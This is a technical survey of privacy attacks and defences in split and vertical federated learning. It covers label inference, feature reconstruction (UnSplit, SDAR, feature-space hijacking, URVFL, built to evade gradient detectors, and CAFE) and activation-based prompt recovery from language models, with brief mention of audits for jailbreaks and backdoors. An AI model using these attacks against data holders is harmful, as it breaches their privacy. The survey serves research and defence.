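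A lemma borrowed from work on backdoor attacks shows that the separation is reliable when the squared distance between the two class means is at least $6\sigma^2/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the smaller class's share of the records and $\sigma$ measures the spread within the classes. If the smaller class makes up a tenth of the records, the means have to be nearly $8\sigma$ apart.

Activations separate the labels less cleanly in advertising data. Their leak AUC was about 0.78 on Criteo and 0.73 on Avazu, whereas the cosine attack on Criteo's gradients reached 1. The joint model's AUC on new records was about 0.78 on Criteo and 0.75 on Avazu, and Sun and colleagues observed that the activation attack never did better than the model. This is to be expected, because an activation reveals only a prediction of the label unless the weights have memorised the record. The bottom model sees only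 features, so a user who showed every sign of buying and then didn't has an activation like a buyer's. A returned gradient is computed from the label itself, so it reveals that the user didn't buy.

With more than two classes, an attacker can use k-means, which assigns each record to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) applies k-means to both activations and gradients. According to the paper, activations may be of little use early in training, before the bottom model has learned to separate the classes.

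Sun and colleagues also propose a defence in which the label party adds a term to its loss that penalises statistical dependence between activations and labels, measured by distance correlation. On Avazu, this reduced the leak AUC from 0.73 to 0.51, while the model's AUC fell only from 0.753 to 0.750. Because the penalty discourages the bottom model from learning the relationship with the labels, the top model has to recover it and needs more layers. With a strong penalty on Criteo, a three-layer top model had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for a one-layer model.

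### Naming the clusters with one gradient

Clustering does not show which label belongs to each cluster, and comparing cluster sizes does not help when ten classes are equally large. The Label Enumeration Attack by Jiang and colleagues matches clusters to labels by comparing simulated gradients with the first real one. In two-class logistic regression, for example, the gradient with respect to the attacker's weights is the average of each record's features multiplied by its residue. If the starting weights are small, every predicted probability $p_i$ is close to 0.5, so the residues are about $-0.5$ for one class and $0.5$ for the other. Swapping the two labels reverses the sign of every residue, which reverses the gradient's direction, so the cosine between the simulated and real gradients shows which assignment is right.

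On a breast cancer dataset with a top model that only adds its inputs, the cosine was 0.996 for the right assignment and $-0.438$ for the wrong one. With a trained top model, the values were 0.972 and $-0.723$, respectively. Comparing the weights after training would have led to the wrong assignment in the trained case, where the cosine was 0.946 for the wrong assignment and 0.705 for the right one.

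Ten labels can be assigned to ten clusters in $10!$, or 3,628,800, ways. Jiang and colleagues therefore take two clusters at a time and try every ordered pair of the remaining labels on them, which requires $90+56+30+12+2=190$ simulated models. The attack took 82 minutes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They estimate that trying every assignment would have taken about three years.

The attacker held 18 of the 28 pixel columns of each digit. Using clusters that were 88.7% accurate, the attack correctly identified 94.0% of the digits when the top model only added its inputs together and 82.8% when the top model was trained. On the breast cancer data, it was right for 91.5% to 96.5% of patients. On loan records with neural networks, it scored about 94%, but an attacker who always named the more common class would score about 91%, because that class is roughly ten times as common as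 the other. When the attacker held just one of the ten loan features, the clusters were 48.7% accurate and the attack was 50.8% accurate.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison with model completion is also unfair. They ran model completion without any labelled records, so its predictions could only be guesses, and much of their reported improvement over earlier attacks comes from this comparison.

Joint training contributes little to this attack. The attacker forms the clusters from its own features, which it could do without joining. The gradient reveals only which class each cluster represents, which is a single bit when there are two classes. The results of Jiang and colleagues' countermeasure are consistent with this. The label party secretly permutes the labels before training and translates the predictions back afterwards. This reduced the attack to guessing when the attacker had no labelled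 records and the classes were similar in size. When the attacker had a few labelled records, or the classes differed greatly in size, it could again match the clusters to the true labels.

### Natural alignment

Liu, Xu and colleagues extend this suspicion to clustering and model completion. They argue that bottom models mainly extract features and leave the mapping to labels to the top model. They think the attacks succeed because the groups in the features happen to match the labels. For example, pictures of ten kinds of object fall into roughly ten groups even without training on labels. Jiang and colleagues cite a clustering method that sorts whole CIFAR-10 images with 79% accuracy without using labels. Model completion achieved about the same accuracy on half-images, using 40 labels and a jointly trained bottom model.

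To test the idea, Liu, Xu and colleagues changed the labels but kept the features. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, such as "pet" for cats and dogs, and had the model sort MNIST digits into odd and even. The joint model's accuracy hardly changed, but on MNIST the reported accuracy of model completion fell from 93.9% to 18.7%, and that of k-means clustering fell from 85.5% to 17.0%. They conclude that the high accuracy of such attacks is "largely an illusion".

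The fall on MNIST comes almost entirely from how the accuracies are scaled. Guessing is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten, so Liu, Xu and colleagues divide each accuracy by the chance level of the new task and multiply it by the chance level of the original task. A perfect attack on odd and even digits therefore scores $100\%\div50\%\times10\%=20\%$. Model completion, reported at 18.7%, labelled 93.3% of the digits correctly, and clustering, reported at 17.0%, labelled 85.0% correctly. For the five merged classes of CIFAR-10, the reported 23.5% corresponds to 47.0% of images labelled correctly, up from 29.6% on the original task.

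They also report that the attacks fell below chance on two datasets, SVHN and GTSRB. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clustering did score below chance, at 9.6% compared with 10% for guessing. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic sign, the lowest score was 4.4%, which is above the 2.3% or so expected from uniform guessing.

These figures do not prove the opposite either. An attacker who can recognise a seven also knows that it is odd, so merging classes can't show whether the bottom model has learned anything about oddness. A better test would keep the number of classes the same but define them to cut across the visual groups. The original-task figures for clustering are identical to those that Liu, Xu and colleagues give elsewhere for the earliest cut they tried, so the bottom models were also weak. Fu and colleagues' random bottom model is stronger evidence. It had the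 same features, equally well aligned with the labels, but with 40 known labels it identified 17% of the images, compared with 80% for the trained model. Alignment lets an attacker infer some labels, and joint training makes this much easier when few labels are known.

### Does label information grow with depth?

Liu, Xu and colleagues support their account of the two models with a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information $I(T;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid T)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $T$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $T_1,\dots,T_n$ are the outputs of the bottom model's layers and $S_1,\dots,S_m$ those of the top model's, the theorem states that

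$$I(X;Y)\le I(T_1;Y)\le\dots\le I(T_n;Y)\le I(S_1;Y)\le\dots\le I(S_m;Y)$$

The proof assumes that the variables form a chain $X\to T_1\to\dots\to S_m\to Y$, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. That describes the model's prediction, which the last layer produces. It does not describe the true label, which exists before the network runs. For true labels the chain is $Y\to X\to T_1\to\dots\to S_m$, and with a single feature party the data-processing inequality gives the reverse order:

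$$I(X;Y)\ge I(T_1;Y)\ge\dots\ge I(S_m;Y)$$

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so anything an attacker could work out from a late layer, it could also work out from an earlier one by doing the computation itself. Reading $Y$ as the prediction does not fix the theorem, because with one feature party and deterministic layers, every layer's output then determines $Y$ completely and all the inequalities become equalities.

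With several feature parties, information about the label can increase at one point, the top model's first layer. That layer combines activations from all the parties, so it can contain more about the label than any single party's activation. Liu, Xu and colleagues' estimates jump at that layer as the number of parties grows, on three of their five datasets.

They also estimated that the top model's most informative layer held between 13 and 307 times as much label information as the bottom model's. With one feature party, even the lowest ratio is impossible on MNIST. A layer can hold at most about 3.3 bits of information about which of ten equally common digits an image shows. The top model was right 97% of the time using only that party's activations, so by Fano's inequality those activations must have contained about 3 bits.

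The estimates more probably measure how easy the label is to read. An estimator working from a limited sample detects information when records with the same label lie close together, but misses information that takes several more layers of computation to extract. An attacker with 40 labels has much the same limitation, so Liu, Xu and colleagues' practical advice can be right even though the theorem is wrong for true labels.

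### Moving the cut

The advice is to move the cut layer earlier, giving the feature party fewer layers and the label party more while the whole network stays the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried cuts from the second-last layer of the network back to the fifth-last:

| Dataset | Clustering, latest cut | Clustering, earliest cut | Completion, latest cut | Completion, earliest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
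| MNIST | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| SVHN | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| GTSRB | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The joint model's accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The clustering attack's accuracy fell sharply on three datasets. The model completion attack's accuracy fell less, and on MNIST it dropped by less than three points. The claim that moving the cut by three layers reduces these attacks to guessing is therefore too strong.

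By the data-processing inequality, an earlier activation contains at least as much information about the label as a later one. The defence therefore makes the label harder to extract without removing it, and an attacker with more labelled records could train a deeper inference head to make up for the missing layers. The label party must also be able to enforce the cut. Sun and colleagues assume that the feature party may choose the depth of its bottom model as long as its activations have the agreed length, and such a party could add the layers back. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that activations from an earlier layer also retain more of the raw features, which weakens the feature party's privacy, and they recommend against moving the cut too far.

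### Hiding part of the bottom model

The other approach leaves the cut where it is and keeps the feature party from ever holding its complete bottom model. *VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with secret sharing. It splits each weight $w$ in certain layers into two random-looking numbers that add up to $w$, and gives one to each party. Neither number alone reveals anything about $w$, but the parties can run and train the layer together by exchanging further masked values.

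Secret sharing is slow, so VMask applies it only to the layers where it helps most. The label party trains a shadow model, a copy of the feature party's architecture, on a small dataset of its own. After each pass through the data, it attacks the shadow model by model completion. If the attack's accuracy exceeds a chosen limit, the label party masks the layer whose gradients have been largest so far in training, then the layer with the next largest, until the accuracy falls below the limit.

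On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, VMask reduced the accuracy of the model completion attack from 72.9% to 17.5%, while the joint model's accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 92.0%. The choice of layers mattered, since masking the same number of layers at random left the attack at 65.3%. VMask was less effective on text. With DistilBERT, a language model, the attack's accuracy stayed about eight points above what it would be with a random bottom model.

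Tan and colleagues ran twelve other defences for comparison, and two of them did worse than their inventors' results suggest. The distance-correlation penalty left the model completion attack at 58.0% on the same CIFAR-10 task, and on news articles it cut the joint model's accuracy from 92.6% to 25.3%. Arazzi, Nicolazzo and Nocera (2024), in *KDk A Defense Mechanism Against Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, train on softened labels that spread probability over the $k$ most likely classes, and report that attacks lose more than 60% of their performance. In Tan and colleagues' test, attack performance fell from 72.9% to 59.7%.

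Tan and colleagues emphasise that VMask took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training on DistilBERT, but on ResNet-18 each pass took about 319 seconds instead of 14. The label party also needs to know the feature party's architecture and have suitable data for the shadow model, typically 1% to 5% as much as the feature party has.

The security argument has a gap. The feature party knows each masked layer's inputs and outputs, so it can try to solve for the weights. This attempt fails for a fully connected layer if the batch is smaller than the number of inputs. For a convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights over an image, Tan and colleagues' condition for preventing recovery requires a large grid. With an image 32 pixels square and the usual padding and stride of 1, the grid would have to be more than 17 pixels wide. VGG13, one of the networks they tested, uses 3 by 3 grids,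 so by their condition a feature party could recover the weights of its early layers.

The feature party may not even need the weights. It sees the output of every layer, so it can save the true activation of each training record during training, then cluster those activations or train a classifier on them. Tan and colleagues leave attacks on activations to other defences and measure only what the feature party could do with the masked model.

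## How activations and predictions reveal private features

The label party can also try to reconstruct features it has never seen from the activations and predictions it receives. How well this works depends mainly on what it knows about the bottom model. With the model's weights, it can sometimes calculate the features exactly, but otherwise it has to build a substitute for the model.

### Solving for the features

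*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that uses the finished model's predictions. In its example, a bank and a financial technology company assess credit card applicants together. The bank holds the labels and each applicant's age and income. The company holds each applicant's deposit and a figure for online shopping. A secure protocol hides every intermediate value, so during prediction the bank sees only the confidence scores, which are the model's probabilities for each class. The bank also knows all the model's weights, including those on the company's features.

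In logistic regression with several classes, the model has a set of weights $w^{(k)}$ for each class $k$ and computes $z_k = w^{(k)}\cdot x$. Softmax turns these numbers into the scores $v_k$, and its denominator cancels when the bank compares two of them:

$$\ln v_k - \ln v_{k+1} = z_k - z_{k+1} = (w^{(k)}-w^{(k+1)})\cdot x$$

Each neighbouring pair of classes therefore gives the bank one linear equation in the company's features. Luo and colleagues work through an applicant aged 25 with an income of 2,000, whose deposit is 8,000 and whose shopping figure is 3:

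| Class | Weight on age | Weight on income | Weight on deposit | Weight on shopping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 | 0.867 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.049 |

For the first two classes, the left-hand side is $\ln(0.867/0.084)=2.334$. The bank's own features account for $25\times0.02-2{,}000\times0.0003=-0.1$ of this, which leaves 2.434 for the deposit $d$ and the shopping figure $s$. The same calculation for the second and third classes leaves $-1.511$. The bank then solves

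$$0.0003\,d+0.01\,s=2.434,\qquad -0.0002\,d+0.03\,s=-1.511$$

and gets $d=8{,}011.8$ and $s=3.046$. The answers are slightly off only because the scores have three decimal places.

With $c$ classes, the bank has $c-1$ equations. It can recover the company's features exactly if there are at most $c-1$ of them and none of the equations follows from the others. With two classes, the bank can therefore recover only a single unknown feature exactly. On a dataset with 11 classes, the attack recovered ten unknown features without error. When there are more unknowns than equations, the bank takes the solution with the smallest length, which misses whatever part of the record the equations do not constrain.

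Rounding the scores to fewer decimal places weakens the attack. With two, the same applicant's deposit comes out as 8,218 and the shopping figure as 2.1. With one, the third score becomes zero, which has no logarithm. In Luo and colleagues' tests, rounding to one decimal place made the attack worse than random guessing, while rounding to three hardly affected it.

A decision tree that returns only a class can still reveal private features. The bank uses its own features to rule out branches of the tree. In Luo and colleagues' example, the applicant's age and income narrow five possible paths to two, and the predicted class leaves only one, which reveals that the applicant's deposit exceeds 5,000.

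The leak depends on the bank knowing the company's weights. Because the applicants are new, it does not depend on anything the model memorised about its training records. Luo and colleagues think a bank would need the whole model to justify its decisions. In ordinary split learning, each party keeps its own layers, so the bank could not write down the equations.

### Guessing features with a generator

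Neural networks do not give linear equations, so Luo and colleagues train a second network, the generator, to guess the missing features. The generator takes the bank's features for one applicant and some random numbers, and outputs a guess at the company's features. The bank runs its own features and the guess through the joint model, compares the result with the real prediction, and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. Over many applicants, the generator learns which values are consistent with both the predictions and the bank's own data. A random forest has no gradients, so the bank first trains a neural network to imitate it.

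Luo and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1, then measure the attack's success by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the guessed and true values. In a test on bank marketing records with 40% of the features unknown, the attack's error was 0.122, compared with 0.246 for random guessing.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because its randomness adds to the error. An attacker that always answered 0.5 would have had an error between 0.16 and 0.18 on the same data, depending on which of Luo and colleagues' two random baselines the estimate is based on. Without the bank's own features as input, the generator's error was 0.171, which is no better. The attack therefore works mostly through correlations between the two parties' features, and Luo and colleagues found that it recovers weakly correlated features poorly. Rounding the scores has little effect on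 the attack, since even coarse scores preserve the general pattern.

### Searching for an input that fits

An activation gives the attacker many more numbers to work with than a prediction. If the label party knows the bottom model's weights $\theta$, it can start from a random input $x'$ and adjust it until the model produces the activation it received. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, give the general form, which in the notation used so far is

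$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_{x'}\;\|G(x';\theta)-H\|^2+\lambda R(x')$$

The first term measures how far the guess's activation is from the real one. The second, $R$, penalises implausible inputs, because several inputs may produce almost the same activation. For images, $R$ is often total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images.

A label party does not usually have $\theta$, though an auditor with white-box access would. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) assumes that the attacker knows only the architecture, meaning the type and size of each layer. The attack needs no auxiliary data, which is data like the victim's that the attacker collects itself. The attacker starts with a copy of the bottom model with random weights and a random input. It adjusts the input for a while with the weights fixed, then the weights with the input fixed,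 and repeats this until the copy's activation matches the real one. Erdoğan and colleagues found that adjusting both at once often gave poor results.

The UnSplit experiments used small image datasets. When the client ran a single layer, the error after training was 0.048 on handwritten digits and 0.084 on pictures of clothing. On the digits, the copied layer reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 98% for the original.

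UnSplit has trouble with deeper bottom models because it must infer both the input and the weights from the output alone. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight and outputs 6, the input could be 3 with a weight of 2, or 2 with a weight of 3. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, ran UnSplit against bottom models of 9 to 15 layers and got no recognisable images at any depth. Each batch took more than an hour.

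### Training a decoder on a substitute

Zhu and colleagues' own attack, SDAR, uses auxiliary data instead. The label party collects labelled images similar to the private ones, but does not need any of the private images themselves. It follows the protocol exactly, and after each ordinary training step it does some extra work:

1. It runs auxiliary images through a simulator, which is its substitute for the bottom model, and then through the real top model. It adjusts the simulator so that the top model classifies these images correctly, and leaves the top model unchanged.
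2. It trains a discriminator, a network that tells real activations from simulated ones, and adjusts the simulator to fool it.
3. It trains a decoder to turn the simulator's activations back into the auxiliary images.
4. It applies the decoder to the real activations. A second discriminator compares the results with genuine images, and the label party adjusts the decoder to make them look more genuine.

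The decoder reconstructs the private images from the real activations. The first discriminator matters most. Without it, the simulator can classify the auxiliary images well but represent them quite differently from the real bottom model, and a decoder trained on that simulator fails on real activations. On CIFAR-10, removing the first discriminator raised the error from 0.021 to 0.058, while removing the second raised it only to 0.023.

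Zhu and colleagues compared SDAR with PCAT, an attack by Gao and Zhang that also trains a substitute and a decoder but has no discriminators. The network was ResNet-20, which has nine main blocks, and the attacker's auxiliary set was as large as the private one:

| Blocks run by the feature party | SDAR's error | PCAT's error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 |
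| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and filling every picture with the dataset's average colour would give an error of about 0.06. At the deepest cut, PCAT did little better than this baseline. SDAR's pixels at that cut were typically off by 15% of the pixel range, and its images were still recognisable.

SDAR can work with less auxiliary data and less knowledge of the bottom model than it had in this test. With auxiliary data only 5% as large as the private set, its error at the deepest cut was 0.030. When the attacker knew only the size of the bottom model's input and output, not its architecture, the error was 0.026. The auxiliary images need labels, and the attack does not work if they include classes that the private data lacks.

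### Steering the bottom model

UnSplit and SDAR are passive attacks, so the feature party cannot detect them from the attacker's messages. An active attacker instead uses the gradients it returns to change the bottom model into one the attacker can invert.

*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) introduced an attack called feature-space hijacking. The attacker uses auxiliary images, which need no labels, to train an encoder and a decoder that reconstructs images from the encoder's activations. It also trains a discriminator to tell the encoder's activations from the victim's. During joint training, the attacker ignores the agreed task and returns gradients that push the victim's activations towards the encoder's. Eventually the decoder can reconstruct the victim's private images from the victim's activations. Keeping the labels and the last layers at the feature party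 does not prevent this, because the attacker can send forged inputs to those layers and ignore the gradients that come back.

The feature party may notice that its gradients have nothing to do with the task. *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested two detectors that look for this. With SplitGuard, the feature party occasionally puts random labels on a batch and checks whether the gradients change as they would in honest training. Gradient Scrutinizer checks whether gradients for records with different labels are further apart than gradients for records with the same label. In these tests, both detectors caught feature-space hijacking on images, and the feature party then stopped updating its model.

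URVFL is designed to pass these checks. Before joint training starts, the attacker trains an encoder and a decoder on complete, labeled auxiliary records. It then replaces the top model with a discriminator that has two outputs for each class. With handwritten digits, for example, one output is for sevens encoded by the attacker's encoder and another is for sevens encoded by the victim's bottom model. For each private record, the attacker returns the gradient that would make the discriminator more likely to classify the activation as the encoder's and assign it the correct class. The gradient therefore varies with the label, as it would in honest training, while it trains the bottom model to produce activations like the encoder's. Finally, the decoder reconstructs the victim's features from the bottom model's activations and the attacker's own features.

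Yao and colleagues gave each side half of the features and the attacker an auxiliary set a tenth as large as the training set. The errors below are for the victim's half:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Credit records | Device network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator (Luo and colleagues) | 0.553 | 0.329 | 0.387 | 1.182 | 2.254 |
| SDAR | 0.084 | 0.307 | 0.136 | 0.533 | 1.608 |
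| Hijacking, no detector | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.103 | 0.503 | 1.577 |
| Hijacking, SplitGuard running | 0.516 | 0.177 | 0.311 | 0.788 | 1.690 |
| URVFL, with or without a detector | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.419 | 1.382 |

Pixel values here range from $-1$ to 1, so the image errors are four times as large as they would be on Zhu and colleagues' scale. URVFL's 0.030 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 0.008 on that scale, which is very accurate. SDAR's 0.307 corresponds to 0.077, far worse than in Zhu and colleagues' own tests, though here it had only half-images and less auxiliary data.

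The results are much weaker for tabular data, which vertical federated learning usually uses. Yao and colleagues rescaled these features to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. URVFL has a lower error than that on the credit records. On the network traffic, every attack does worse than guessing the average, unless the columns they reconstructed vary much more than the rest.

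The claim that URVFL is undetectable also rests on tests with two detectors, SplitGuard and Gradient Scrutinizer, that don't fit vertical federated learning. Both need to know or change the labels, which the attacker holds in this setting. They suit split learning in which the client has the labels and shares them with the server. A platform that does not know who bought anything could not run either detector, so it might miss even the cruder hijacking attack.

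The four attacks on activations differ in what they require:

| Attack | Follows the protocol | Knowledge of the bottom model | Auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | Yes | Architecture | None |
| SDAR | Yes | Input and output sizes; the architecture helps a little | Similar records with labels |
| Feature-space hijacking | No | Input and output sizes; the architecture helps | Similar records, no labels needed |
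| URVFL | No | Input and output sizes; a similar architecture helps a lot | Similar complete records with labels |

### Recovering a batch from its gradients

Some systems send a central server the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, averaged over a batch. *CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that large batches do not necessarily hide individual records. As with labels, a larger batch leaves more solutions that fit the same gradient. CAFE avoids this by using the server's knowledge of which records are in each batch.

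Suppose that three records contribute unknown amounts $a$, $b$ and $c$ to a gradient. Three batches, each containing two of the records, give the totals $a+b=5$, $b+c=7$ and $a+c=6$. No single total determines any of the contributions, but together they give $a=2$, $b=3$ and $c=4$.

CAFE applies this to the model's first fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Let $h_n$ be the layer's input for record $n$, $W$ its weights, $b$ the constants it adds to its outputs (the bias), and $r_n$ the gradient of that record's loss with respect to the layer's output. For a batch of $B$ records, the server receives

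$$\nabla_b=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n}r_n,\qquad \nabla_W=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n}h_n r_n^{\top}$$

The attack has three steps. First, the server finds a value of $r_n$ for every record that fits the bias gradients of many overlapping batches. Second, it keeps these values fixed and finds the inputs $h_n$ that fit the weight gradients. Third, it searches for smooth images that reproduce the gradients and, when passed through the earlier layers, give the $h_n$ found in the second step. This last condition rules out most of the wrong solutions.

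Jin and colleagues recovered batches of 100 images, the most their hardware could handle. They report that an earlier attack had recovered recognisable images from batches of up to 48. In one demonstration, four parties held parts of each image, and each batch contained 40 images, or 5% of the dataset.

The assumptions are strong. The server must know all the weights, including those of the parties' own layers, and which records are in each batch. The first step also works best if a record's $r_n$ stays about the same from one batch to the next. This is strictly true only if the model is not changing, though Jin and colleagues also report success during training. The bias gradients of one batch provide one equation for each coordinate of $r_n$, so separating 800 records this way takes at least 800 batches, or 40 passes through the data with batches of 40. A system with millions of customers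 would rarely train long enough. Jin and colleagues also propose a defence in which the parties upload fake gradients that still allow the model to train.

### Depth, width and the attacker's data

Reconstruction from activations gets harder as the feature party runs more layers. SDAR's error rose two and a half times between the fourth and seventh blocks of ResNet-20. Early layers keep edges, colours and textures, while later ones increasingly keep only what helps identify the object. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend an earlier cut to protect labels, but this makes the features easier to reconstruct.

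Cutting the network at a deeper layer does not by itself guarantee privacy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. In the standard version of ResNet-20, the activation has 8,192 numbers after the fourth block and 4,096 after the seventh, so even at the deepest cut in Zhu and colleagues' main tests, the activation is larger than the image. When they moved the cut to the ninth block, leaving the label party with only 650 weights, SDAR's error was still falling at the end of training.

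Layer width has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues doubled and halved the number of filters, which detect patterns in each layer's input, and found that wider models leaked more. They argue that many earlier attacks looked strong because researchers had tested them on unusually wide and shallow bottom models.

A mismatch between the attacker's auxiliary data and the victim's data weakens the attack more than a shortage of auxiliary data does. When Yao and colleagues trained URVFL's encoder on pictures of clothing and attacked handwritten digits, the attack's error rose from 0.013 to between 0.11 and 0.23. Using photographs from Tiny ImageNet to attack CIFAR-10 raised it from at most 0.03 to between 0.17 and 0.19. Using the wrong type of encoder had a similar effect. The error on CIFAR-10 was 0.25 when the attacker used plain fully connected layers against a convolutional model. An encoder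 of the right type with too many layers worked almost as well as an exact match. Splitting the victim's features among more parties also weakened the attack.

### Sending less of the activation

A feature party can also train its bottom model to reveal less. NoPeek adds a penalty for statistical dependence between inputs and activations, using the same distance correlation that Sun and colleagues used to protect labels. On CIFAR-100, a moderate penalty nearly doubled SDAR's error, from 0.022 to 0.041, and lowered accuracy on the training images from 96.3% to 94.3%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the defence is not viable, because SDAR's images were still recognisable under the strongest penalty they tried. That conclusion seems harsh for the moderate penalty, though accuracy on training images shows little about how much accuracy would fall on new ones. Even a penalty that lowered accuracy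 by four points had almost no effect against URVFL on handwritten digits.

In *CausShield*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (June 2026) proposed that the feature party send only the part of the activation that the task needs. They reason that images of one class share the features that determine the class, such as shape, but differ in background and lighting. An attacker who receives only the shared part should be unable to tell which image it came from.

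The feature party has no labels, so it needs another way to find out what is relevant. Before training, it makes a second version of each image with similar shapes but different colours. Before each round of training, it runs both versions through a copy of its bottom model and measures how each coordinate of one activation correlates with each coordinate of the other across the batch. If $C$ is the table of these correlations, it adjusts the copy to minimise

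$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|C-I\|_F^2$$

where $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the norm adds up the squared differences. This makes each coordinate respond in the same way to both versions, so that it ignores colour, and discourages coordinates from repeating each other. A second network scores how much each coordinate contributes, and further training puts more useful information into the weaker ones. The resulting activation has as many numbers as before.

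On CIFAR-10, CausShield raised URVFL's reconstruction error from 0.017 to 0.069, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The joint model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 69.2%, a loss that Jiang and colleagues describe as almost negligible. Accuracy fell more on the other datasets, by 4.8 points on ImageNet and 5.3 points on CIFAR-100.

Squared error probably overstates how well CausShield protects images. CausShield removes colour and keeps shape, and a picture with the right outlines in the wrong colours has a large squared error. For a face or a signature, the shape may be what the owner wants to hide. Structural similarity compares patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical images. By that measure, a rival defence that adds noise fitted to each image protected CIFAR-10 about as well as CausShield, with a similarity of 0.416 compared with 0.415. Accuracy with the rival defence was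 66.7%, so CausShield still struck a better balance between accuracy and privacy, but by a smaller margin than the squared errors of 0.069 and 0.042 suggest.

The theoretical argument for CausShield is weaker than the experiments. Jiang and colleagues prove that the irrelevant part of an activation carries most of the reconstruction risk, but they assume that activations respond far more strongly to irrelevant features than to relevant ones, which is nearly the same claim. They also tested CausShield against only two attacks, UnSplit and URVFL. Zhu and colleagues had adapted their SDAR attack to the NoPeek defense by training the simulator with NoPeek's penalty, and an attacker could try the same with CausShield by applying its procedure to the auxiliary images.

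## What an auditor can recover from activations

An auditor may want a language model's activations because they can reveal problems that don't appear in its answers. Researchers have used them to detect factual errors, attempts to get round safety rules, and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same activations often reveal the model's input, sometimes almost word for word.

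A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through its layers, each of which produces one activation per token. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers. Identifying one of 128,000 tokens takes 17 bits, far fewer than an activation can hold. An attacker reconstructing text can test guesses from this finite vocabulary, while one reconstructing images has to approximate every pixel.

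### The auditor as attacker

Dong and colleagues describe an attacker who is an honest-but-curious auditor. The auditor has permission to see activations for a safety audit, stores them, and later tries to recover the prompts. It knows which layer the activations came from and can run its own text through the model, but it doesn't tamper with the model or contact the users.

They consider this attacker with and without the model's weights. They call access without the weights black-box, but in the terms of Casper and colleagues it is grey-box, since the attacker still sees activations. They expect an auditor to lack the weights, and think of the attacker who has them mainly as a server that runs some of the model's layers for a client. An auditor with white-box access would also have the server's advantages.

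### Searching for the prompt with the weights in hand

An attacker who has the model's weights can search for an input whose activations match the ones it received, as in the attacks on images. The search is harder for text because tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't change one gradually into another. An earlier method, token selection, gets around this by adjusting a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary at each position. On Llama-2 it recovered no tokens, even from the second layer.

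Dong and colleagues ignore the vocabulary at first. In their embedding recovery attack, the attacker starts with a vector of zeros at every position and adjusts these vectors freely. If $E$ contains the guessed embeddings, $\psi_l$ is the model's first $l$ layers, $H$ contains the activations received and $d$ is a measure of distance, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{E}=\arg\min_{E}\; d\big(\psi_l(E),\,H\big)$$

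It then replaces each vector with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

The method works well for early layers. In deeper ones, the gradients that guide the search explode, reaching about $10^{12}$ at the eighth layer. For these layers, the second attack, token basis selection, writes each guessed embedding as

$$e_t=\tfrac{5}{\pi}\arctan(z_t B)$$

and adjusts $z_t$ instead of $e_t$. $B$ contains 4,096 perpendicular directions computed from the model's table of embeddings, and the arctangent keeps every number in $e_t$ between $-2.5$ and $2.5$. Dong and colleagues partly credit the smaller search, because token selection has to adjust 128,000 numbers per token on Llama-3. But embedding recovery also adjusts only 4,096, so the advantage over that attack must come from the bound and the change of coordinates.

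### Results by layer and model

The main measure is token F1, the F1 score for the prompt's tokens on a scale from 0 to 100. On 479 short prompts of at most 63 tokens, run through Llama-2, the results were:

| Layer, out of 32 | Attack | Token F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding recovery | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Embedding recovery | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| 8 | Token basis selection | 82.6 | 48.2% |
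| 16 | Token basis selection | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Token basis selection | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Token basis selection | 56.0 | 4.0% |

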